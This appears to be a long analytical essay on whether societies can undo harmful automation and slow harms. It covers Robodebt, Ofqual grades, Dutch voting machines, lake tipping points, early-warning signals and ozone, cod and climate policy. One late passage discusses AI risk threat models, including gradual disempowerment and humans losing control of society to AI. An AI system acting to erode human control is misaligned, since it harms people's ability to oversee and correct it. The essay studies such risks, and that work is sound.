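Governments have made some of the fastest and slowest reversals. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award A-level grades, which largely decide university admission, without exams. Teachers proposed grades and ranked their pupils in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual's algorithm then used the rankings to distribute grades similar to those earlier pupils at the school had received. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could therefore miss a top grade, however highly the teacher rated them.

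When students got their results on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested outside government offices, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party objected. On 17 August the government gave each student the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. It could act this quickly because Ofqual already held the teachers' grades. But by then some universities had given away places, and some students had to wait a year.

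Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted much longer. From 2016 the government automated its search for people who had received too much in benefits. The system took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a claimant earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, and the government would demand money back unless the claimant could prove what they had actually earned, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

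Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method would require a change in the law. By January 2017 people were publicising false debts online, and from that March members of an appeals tribunal ruled that the averages could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so no higher court could settle the question. When a woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, officials reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, shortly before it conceded another woman's case.

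Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money it had collected and later paid compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and linked it to suicides, which refunds could not undo. The victims were identifiable and there were people with the authority to find the scheme unlawful, but officials could defeat each challenge separately while the scheme continued.

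The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows that people can be largely responsible for harm that seems to come from a machine. The tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often making them repay a whole year's benefits because of a small error. A computer model that used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor helped officials choose whom to check. But officials made the demands, and the country's highest administrative court accepted their all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Switching off the model would have left that harsh repayment rule in place. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept investigating. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation took years longer.

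Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined records from several public bodies to flag people for possible fraud investigations, and officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it, ruling that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The campaigners who sued did not have to identify anyone it had wrongly accused. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

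### Voting machines, throttles and sextants

The Dutch return to paper ballots is the best evidence that a country can reverse automation on principle, even when the automation is nearly complete. By 2006 about 90% of Dutch voters used voting computers. That October, campaigners showed on television that anyone left alone with a machine for a few minutes could replace the chips that held its program. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided in May 2008 to return to paper and red pencils, though the campaigners had shown only that someone could rig an election without being caught.

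In Germany, about two million people voted on similar machines in the 2005 election. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that using them had been unconstitutional, because any citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. The judges had no evidence that the machines had miscounted, and they let the result stand. Ireland spent more than €50 million on an electronic voting system but used it only in trials in 2002. An expert commission could not vouch for the system's accuracy and secrecy, and the government abandoned it in 2009.

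Returning to hand-counted paper ballots was relatively easy because hardly anyone needs training to mark or count them, elections are years apart, and no country loses business to its neighbours by counting votes by hand. A benefits office that wanted its caseworkers back would have to train them and keep processing claims in the meantime, though it too might not lose business by switching.

The US Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers after a collision. In August 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had been moving control of the ship's speed from one touchscreen to another. They did not realise that the screens were now controlling the two propeller shafts separately, so when they slowed one shaft, the ship turned into the tanker's path. Investigators blamed poor training and oversight as well as the design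 of the controls. Sailors told the Navy they preferred physical throttles, and it announced the change in August 2019. The rest of the bridge remained largely computerised.

The US Navy started teaching navigation by the stars again without waiting for an accident. The Naval Academy had dropped the subject in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy might disable or hack the satellites. The academy could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. The new instruction took only about three hours, which was too short to make anyone good at the method but enough to introduce it.

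### What made reversal possible

A reversal should be easier if the failure is sharp, its victims are identifiable, a court or regulator can order a change, and the old staff or method is still available. The table compares ten of the cases on these four points.

| Case | From public challenge to reversal | Sharp failure | Identifiable victims | Court or regulator could order it | Old staff or method available |
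|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | 4 days | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Commonwealth Bank | about 4 weeks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dutch voting machines | 19 months | no | no | yes | yes |
| SyRI | about 2 years | no | no | yes | yes |
| Navy throttles | 2 years | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | over 2 years | no | yes | yes, but it long sided with the tax office | yes |
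| Robodebt | almost 3 years | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Klarna | unclear | no | no | no | partly |
| Ford | unclear | no | partly | no | partly |
| Navigation by the stars | no challenge needed | no | no | no | partly |

The two fastest reversals met all four conditions. Robodebt had victims and a tribunal, but its reversal still took almost three years. Only the last condition holds at least partly in every row. No rival clearly gained from the retreat in any of the cases. Ford and the Commonwealth Bank would have lost more by persisting, and the governments had no competitors for the work. For now, many other firms may also be able to rehire people without giving up an advantage. Angelo (2026) reports that a survey of 350 executives at large companies by the research firm Gartner found no link between cutting staff and higher returns.

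But a list of reversals can't prove which conditions are necessary. A firm that wants its people back but can't find them probably won't make the news as a reversal. The last column would then look the same whether available staff make success likely or merely come with it. Researchers would need to compare these cases with failed attempts to reverse automation and with harmful systems that nobody tried to remove. News reports also favour famous companies and embarrassing mistakes, so the sample is weak evidence of how often organisations correct themselves.

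Optimists can point to very different institutions that admitted mistakes and acted, in several cases within weeks. The Netherlands gave up voting computers after nearly everyone had started using them, and Ford hired experienced engineers again after letting some go. These cases show that automation can sometimes be undone.

A sceptic can answer that most of the firms brought people back because the machines performed badly. The Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) observes that at Ford, Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank and IBM, routine work was easy to automate. The firms needed people for the rest, but that share may shrink as AI improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company rehires whenever its AI mishandles more than 10% of enquiries. If the AI starts at 20% and its error rate halves every year, the company has no reason to rehire after the first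 year. Its customers and employees may have just as little influence over it as before.

The sceptic is largely right about the firms, with Toyota as a partial exception. The argument fits governments less well, because the German judges and the court in The Hague objected to systems that ordinary people could not check, whether or not those systems worked. Both courts relied on existing rights. If a benefits office's AI system made fewer mistakes than its caseworkers had, the office would have no commercial reason to bring the caseworkers back. A family could still challenge the system if the law entitled the family to a decision that a person could explain and overrule. The EU's postponed rules on human oversight might eventually give families part of that protection.

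## Sudden shifts inside gradual change

The Commonwealth Bank could undo its job cuts within weeks because little else had changed. Some systems stay changed even after people restore the old conditions, and they may show little change until shortly before they shift. Ecologists have studied this most closely in shallow lakes.

In a clear lake, plants cover the bed. They hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to grow. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues explained in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) that farms and towns can add nutrients to such a lake for years with little visible effect. Once nutrients pass a certain level, algae cloud the water, most of the plants die, and fish stir up the bare mud, which keeps the water murky. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants collapsed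 in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. They returned only in the 1990s, when phosphorus was far below the level at which they had collapsed.

A critical transition is an abrupt change in a system's state that occurs when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. A system shows hysteresis when undoing a change requires pushing conditions back well past the point at which the change occurred.

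### A model with two resting points

One short equation produces both effects:

dx/dt = *a* + *x* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as how murky a lake is, and *a* is the pressure on it. The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero. With no pressure (*a* = 0), it can rest at −1 (clear water) or 1 (murky water).

Suppose the lake starts clear and the pressure *a* rises slowly. When *a* reaches 0.38, *x* has risen only from −1 to −0.63. At *a* = 0.385 the lower resting point disappears, and *x* jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. Bringing *a* back to 0.38 barely changes *x*, because the system can also rest near 1.15 at that pressure. Removing the pressure entirely lowers *x* only to 1. The lake clears only when *a* falls to −0.385.

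If *a* rises by 0.01 a month from zero, an observer gets 38 monthly readings before the jump. At any of those readings, people could lower *a*, and *x* would smoothly follow it back. After the jump, lowering *a* at the same rate takes about 77 months to clear the lake, and seems to achieve little for nearly all of that time. Slow change gives people many chances to observe the problem, but the chance to reverse it easily ends without warning. Economic lock-in is different because people can leave it at once if somebody pays.

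In the model, recovery can also be easier if the response comes soon after the threshold is crossed and the pressure has not gone far beyond it. If *a* stops at 0.395, just past the threshold, *x* takes about ten time units to climb from −0.58 to −0.34. Cutting *a* to 0.3 before *x* reaches −0.34 lets it fall back by itself.

The other way is to push the state itself. At *a* = 0.3 the murky lake rests at *x* = 1.13, and a single push that takes *x* below −0.34 clears it. In real lakes, people do this by removing fish. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, wrote that a temporary cut in the fish stock can often switch a murky lake to a stable clear state. This works only if the nutrient level is not too high, just as no push lasts in the model when *a* is above 0.385. The results have also not lasted as long as ecologists hoped, as Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues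 noted in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (2022), partly because nutrients stored in the sediment leak back into the water.

### Warning signs

Although *x* moves little before the jump, it recovers much more slowly from disturbances as the threshold nears. A small push away from the resting point shrinks at a rate of 3*x*² − 1, so a fraction e^(1 − 3*x*²) remains after one time unit. At *a* = 0 about 14% remains, and at *a* = 0.3 about 42%. At the threshold the rate is zero, so a small disturbance barely fades.

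Small disturbances constantly affect real systems. The fraction of a disturbance that remains after one time unit is then also the correlation between readings one time unit apart, and it approaches 1 as the system nears the threshold. Successive readings become more alike, but the readings as a whole spread over a wider range because old disturbances linger and add up.

| Pressure *a* | Where *x* rests | Smallest sudden push that tips it | Correlation between readings | Variance compared with *a* = 0 |
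|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 2.3 times |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 10.5 times |

The third column shows why a system that has survived one shock may not survive the next. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, describes Caribbean coral reefs that seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981, as they had from many earlier ones. But fishing had removed many of the fish that ate algae, leaving sea urchins to eat most of it. When a disease killed nearly all the urchins, algae overgrew the reefs. Scheffer and colleagues observe that people tend to focus on the event that triggers a collapse and overlook the slow loss of resilience before it, although the slow changes are usually easier to monitor and control.

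In a 2009 review of warning signs, Scheffer, Dakos and others reported that the correlation between successive readings rose before each of eight abrupt shifts in the ancient climate, including the one that froze Antarctica 34 million years ago. The variance of electrical activity in the brain may also rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes the best test, in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a whole lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signs can occur in nature, though the researchers knew which lake to watch because they were causing the shift.

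### False alarms and missed shifts

Much of the other evidence comes from looking back at systems known to have collapsed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that this can mislead. They compared it with a trial in which the prosecution showed that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description. This did not show that a person who matched was unlikely to be innocent. The lower courts convicted the defendant, but California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

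Even if warning signs precede most collapses, most warning signs may be false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 100 monitored lakes are close to a threshold, and that a test raises the alarm for 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It would give 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so only about 17% of its alarms would be right. Boettiger and Hastings also simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance, without getting any closer to a threshold, and found that the usual warning signs still appeared too often. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

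Shifts can also come without warning. Dakos notes that a rare extreme event may tip a system that was far from its threshold, and that a change in outside disturbances may hide the warning signs. Even when warning signs appear, they can't be used to tell when the shift will come.

To tell a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.42 with reasonable confidence, researchers would also need about 90 readings at each level. Monthly readings would take fifteen years, about three times as long as the shorter estimates for gradual disempowerment. Weekly readings would take three and a half years, provided that disturbances also faded within weeks.

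People complicate matters further by reacting to what they learn. Dakos points out that once traders discover a pattern that predicts the market, they trade on it until it disappears.

### How common thresholds are

It is also unclear how many ecosystems have such thresholds. The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues searched for them in 36 meta-analyses of more than 4,600 measurements of how nature responds to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. Stronger pressure changed the response in 23 meta-analyses. Only three showed a pattern that fitted a new kind of response above a threshold, and none showed two separate clusters of outcomes.

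This doesn't prove that thresholds are rare. Hillebrand's own simulations showed that modest random variation would hide real thresholds. Other ecologists replied that each ecosystem may have a different threshold, so pooling the studies blurs them together. *Special feature*, which introduces a set of papers on long-term records, reports several past cases in which ecosystems reorganised under outside pressure. But if researchers can't find thresholds in thousands of measurements, officials will struggle to keep a safe distance from them.

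Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, pose a more serious challenge, because shallow lakes were supposed to be the clearest example of sudden shifts. They studied 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes had two stable states, averaging several years of readings should separate the clear lakes from the murky ones. Instead, averaging brought the lakes closer to a single line relating nutrients to algae. Nutrients explained about 46% of the variation in algae in single-year readings from all the lakes, and more than 80% in five-year averages.

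Only 99 lakes had five years of data, and the method could miss a few lakes that switch occasionally, so the study doesn't refute the history of Lake Veluwe. It does suggest that most shallow lakes respond to nutrients steadily and predictably, and that a single dramatic case is a poor basis for predicting how other lakes will respond.

A world without thresholds partly supports the reply that slow change can be corrected, because each reduction in pressure brings some improvement and it is never too late to start. But there would also be no sudden change to alarm people. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release about the study, Hillebrand warns that anyone who waits for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up to a shifting baseline.

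Hillebrand, Norberg and colleagues later described the argument over tipping points as a "locked-in" debate, in which the sides may rely on different kinds of evidence. They warned that such disputes let policymakers choose whichever theory suits them and still claim to follow the science.

### When crowds change their minds

Societies can shift abruptly because people often decide whether to act by how many others are already acting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number is zero for one person, one for another, two for another, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

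Granovetter then changed one person, so that the one who would have joined a single rioter now waits for two. The first person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The average number of rioters that people need to see before joining has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. An observer might conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful, although the two crowds were nearly identical.

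A survey of average opinion can't show whether a society is about to act. The 64% of American adults who think AI is developing too fast might include many people who would join a protest of thousands, but the figure doesn't show whether any of them would start one.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who disliked their government hid their views because speaking out was dangerous. Each saw a public that seemed compliant and stayed quiet too. Once small protests went unpunished, some people felt safe enough to join, which made it safer for others. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said without qualification that they had expected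 it.

Kuran's account is a plausible reading of history and Granovetter's crowd is a thought experiment, but *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018) reports an experiment. Damon Centola and colleagues put people into ten online groups and paid them for agreeing on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added members who always used a different one. The others switched to the new name when these members made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when they made up a smaller share.

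The participants had no strong reason to prefer one name to the other, and they did not risk losing a job or going to prison by switching. The figure of a quarter therefore can't be generalised to political change. A committed minority could also work in favour of AI, for instance by persuading the rest of an office that checking the system's decisions is old-fashioned.

Still, these sudden shifts offer a reason for optimism that a steady trend doesn't. A government or an industry may look secure until shortly before people turn against it, so a lack of open resistance is weak evidence that a harm will continue. Hysteresis can also make improvements last. If people came to think it unacceptable for a machine to refuse a benefits claim without human review, that norm might last long after the scandal that produced it.

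Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out such resistance. These accounts include feedback that makes the harm worse, but little that holds it back. He thinks people may react to advanced AI before it arrives, and he calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology a "social singularity". Yet he accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting direct effect.

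Sudden agreement also completes only one of the four steps needed to correct a harm. Besides agreeing with one another, the East Germans needed their government not to shoot protesters and the Soviet Union not to send tanks.

### Whether dependence on AI has a threshold

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with what she calls the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI weaken a society's institutions until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

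Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through networked appliances, and governments watch their citizens constantly. These problems worsen one another. For example, people who can't tell true reports from false ones would find it harder to agree on how to help the unemployed. In the model, each problem raises *a* and shrinks the push that the society can withstand. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such shock or collapse.

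The evidence for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is uneven. Researchers have documented failures that spread through power grids and financial markets, but the claim that harms from AI will combine in a similar way rests mainly on analogies, including ones to greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons stockpiles. Her diagram of rising danger has no units of time, and she leaves the threshold values outside the scope of her paper. The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but gives no way to estimate how likely it is.

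Later writing on AI has not filled this gap. According to Jedlička, Krook (2025) expects a slow decline in human autonomy that ends at a tipping point, where people lose control of society to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks in which one event leads directly to the next from those that arise through feedback loops and cascades. Regulators could use this distinction to choose how to study a risk, but not to locate a threshold. To do that, researchers would need years of measurements of how much people depend on AI, and hardly anybody collects them.

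Organisations could still borrow one method from the ecologists. When Dakos compared warning signs in three models of spreading deserts, only slower recovery after a disturbance had no serious exceptions. A benefits office could switch off its AI system for one day every three months and record how long the staff take to clear the backlog. Suppose they need two days in the first year, three in the second and seven in the third. The office is becoming less able to manage without the system, even if it decides claims as quickly as ever on other days. The manager would have reason to act whether or not a threshold lies ahead, because the next unplanned failure will do more damage than the last.

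## Slow harms that societies saw coming

The cartoonist Scott Adams claimed that people always find a way to avoid a slow disaster once they see it coming. Seven environmental and medical cases provide a rough test of this claim, because in each one somebody described the harm years before governments did much about it.

The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, written with outside experts and published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume examines when the first credible warning of each hazard came and when anyone acted effectively. The gap was usually years or decades, and sometimes more than a century, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. Officials had presumably assumed that any evidence of harm would emerge by itself "in good time for corrective action", which is close to the assumption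 behind the reply about gradual disempowerment.

| Harm | First credible warning | First effective action | Years between | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1987 treaty | 13 | healing, with decades to go |
| Acid rain | 1967 | 1985 treaty | 18 | emissions far lower, some soils still damaged |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | mid-1970s | about 50 | gone from cars, still in soils |
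| Newfoundland cod | 1986 | 1992 closure | 6 | partly recovered, quota in dispute |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | limits in some countries | over 80 so far | rising |
| High Plains groundwater | 1940s | local limits from 2013 | about 70 | still falling in many places |
| Climate change | 1965 | no lasting worldwide cut | over 60 so far | emissions near their record |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. The chemist Robert Angus Smith wrote about acid rain in 1872, for example, but few people understood before 1967 that it crossed borders.

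### Lead in petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors chose a lead compound as a petrol additive to stop its new engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. After about a dozen factory workers died, the Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognized the danger.

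The conference lasted less than seven hours and never reached the discussion of alternatives that the Surgeon General had planned. The company's chemist, Thomas Midgley, had driven a car on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol in 1921 and praised the fuel, though it was expensive. Once the company had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep investigating, which the government did not do. For the next forty years, the companies that sold the additive paid for all the research on it. Their leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in the bodies of Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry. He took this as a sign that lead was natural and harmless, although the villagers' food and utensils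 also contained lead. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as people had before the industrial revolution.

Leaded petrol was ended partly out of concern about poisoning and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting in 1975 to reduce smog. As leaded petrol disappeared, the amount of lead in children's blood fell quickly. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. But lead damages children's brains permanently. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. The case partly supports the optimists, because people could still remove the lead after fifty years of neglect, but they could not repair the harm it had already done.

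### Acid rain and the ozone layer

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned that sulphur from foreign chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Fish eventually disappeared from thousands of them. In 1985 about twenty countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. Britain refused to join, although much of its sulphur blew to Norway, and cut its emissions later. In 1990 the United States passed a law that capped sulphur emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits. Sulphur emissions in Europe and the United States have since fallen by more than 80%.

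Governments acted faster on ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The scientists found the hole largely by luck, while doing research for another purpose, and the European Environment Agency says this gives little reassurance about deliberate monitoring.

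The hole still opens every year, and its size depends heavily on the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, according to NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere. The year before, it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization. The level of ozone-destroying gases is better evidence of whether the treaty is working than a comparison of those two years, which would suggest it is failing. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these gases over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole. WMO expects the ozone there to recover around 2066, some 92 years after the first warning.

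People have also had to correct failures of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was again making CFC-11, a banned gas. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the emissions had very little effect on ozone up to that point.

A second problem is that the negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% escapes. The leak is therefore about 19 times as large as it would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped. Reimann and colleagues calculate that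 the leak could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years.

### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty usually enjoys the cleaner air without contributing to it. The Montreal Protocol put such countries at a disadvantage by restricting their trade. From 1990 its members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and within a few years they also stopped selling them CFCs and stopped buying their refrigerators and other goods that contained CFCs.

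Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 equal countries and that giving up CFCs costs each of them 3 more than it gains from its own cut. Trade in the affected goods is worth 0.1 to a country for each partner it has. If *k* of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins pays 3 and loses its trade with the 99 − *k* outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the *k* members. Joining is therefore better when

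0.1*k* > 3 + 0.1(99 − *k*),

which means when at least 65 others have joined. With fewer members, it is better to stay out.

This reverses the earlier example of a hundred firms, because here the fear of being left out encourages restraint. The hard part is getting the first 65 to join, so the protocol bound nobody until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

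Trade measures can't make every treaty work. If giving up the gases had cost each country 12 instead of 3, the last country would have stayed out even after all the others joined, because its whole trade was worth 9.9. It is also hard to say how much the measures contributed. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone would have been worth over a trillion dollars. The threat to trade probably mattered most to countries with less to gain from protecting the ozone layer.

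### Cod, antibiotics and groundwater

The collapse of the cod off Newfoundland is stronger evidence against the optimists than any global problem, because a single government controlled most of the catch after Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977. In the mid-1980s inshore fishers complained of fewer and smaller fish, and in 1986 biologists they had hired reported that the government was overestimating the stock. Offshore trawlers still caught plenty because they could find the remaining dense shoals. In 1989 government scientists advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but ministers allowed 235,000 because they feared job losses.

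In July 1992 the government closed the fishery for what was supposed to be two years, but the closure lasted until 2024. About 30,000 people lost their work. The six-year delay was the shortest of the seven cases but still too long, because fleets can destroy a fish stock much faster than CFCs destroy the ozone layer.

Canadians now disagree about whether the cod have recovered. The government raised the quota from 18,000 to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 (Government of Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery*, 2025) and to 59,000 in 2026. ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports that the latest assessment puts the stock in the official "healthy zone". The conservation group Oceana Canada objects that the government has overstated the recovery by moving its benchmarks, and that there are few older fish (Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin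 Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance*).

In 2023 government scientists extended their model back to 1954 and lowered the level at which they consider the stock critical. The additional data gave them a good reason to do this, but the change also made the same number of fish look healthier. A separate cod stock in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence remains closed to directed commercial fishing until at least 2029, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

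Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance when he accepted the Nobel Prize in 1945. He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat, breeds resistant bacteria and infects his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works. For decades new antibiotics masked the problem by replacing those that bacteria had become resistant to. In the 1960s a British expert committee foresaw many of the dangers of giving antibiotics to farm animals, but the European Environment Agency found that nobody followed up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s. In 1986 Sweden banned the use of antibiotics to make animals grow faster, and the EU did the same in 2006.

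Antibiotic-resistant infections directly caused about 1.1 million deaths in 2021. The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant. Societies can slow the development of resistance but can't end it without giving up antibiotics, because even correct use favours resistant bacteria.

The depletion of groundwater under the American High Plains shows that a harm can continue even when the people causing it can see it. By the 1940s surveys had found that farmers in Texas were pumping water out faster than rain replaced it. Farmers in one district of north-west Kansas agreed to cut their pumping by 20% from 2013, and did so with little loss of profit. But measurements published in 2025 showed the water table still falling by more than a foot a year in parts of western Kansas, and some areas would take centuries or longer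 to refill.

Recovery is possible in some other places. Jasechko, Perrone and colleagues (2024) analysed 170,000 wells around the world and found that the decline had accelerated in 30% of aquifers. They also found that water levels had risen again in some aquifers, including around Bangkok after Thailand restricted pumping.

### Climate change and repeated chances

Scientific advisers warned President Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. The concentration in the air was 317 parts per million in 1960 (Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025)). It will reach 427.7 in 2026, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Countries will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year. At that rate, the chance of limiting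 warming to 1.5°C will fall below even in less than four years.

Policy and cheaper technology have still made a difference. Emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty economies have cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing, and account for about a quarter of the world's total. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, but partly because of an oil shock that may not last.

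Delay matters more with carbon dioxide than with sulphur, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The world can emit another 1,035 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. If emissions started falling now in a straight line, they could take about 48 years to reach zero. If they stayed level for ten years first, only 28 years would remain for the decline, so each year of waiting shortens it by two years.

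Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, describe climate change as a problem with four features: time is running out, the people who want to solve the problem also cause it, no central authority can impose a solution, and governments put too little weight on the future. They contrast it with American health care. After a plan for universal coverage failed in 1993, its supporters tried again under President Obama. Campaigners against climate change can also try again, but the problem is worse each time, and at some point it will be too late to prevent serious damage.

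The fourth feature explains how a government can keep putting off a reform it sincerely intends to make. Suppose it gives costs and benefits in all later years half the weight of those in the current year. A reform costs 6 in the year it starts and later prevents harm worth 10. Starting now is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the government declines. Starting next year is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2, so it promises to start then. A year later it faces the same choice and postpones again.

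Levin and colleagues compare the solution to a smoker paying a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday. They recommend policies that may start small but are hard to repeal, and that gain supporters and cover more people over time. Solar power fits this advice fairly well. German subsidies from 2000 helped create an industry, prices fell, and other countries then bought panels because they were cheap. CSIRO reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the extra emissions from rising demand, a substantial share but not enough to cancel the increase.

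### What separates the successes from the failures

| Harm | Substitute | Who had to agree | Who lost most from action | Delay before harm | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | cheap once developed | nearly all countries | a few chemical companies | decades | yes, slowly |
| Acid rain | affordable | neighbouring countries | coal mines, power stations | years | mostly |
| Leaded petrol | available early | each country alone | makers of the additive | years | the pollution, not the injuries |
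| Cod | none for the towns | mainly one government | fishers, plant workers | a few years | partly, after decades |
| Antibiotic resistance | few new drugs | all countries | farmers, some patients | years | rarely in full |
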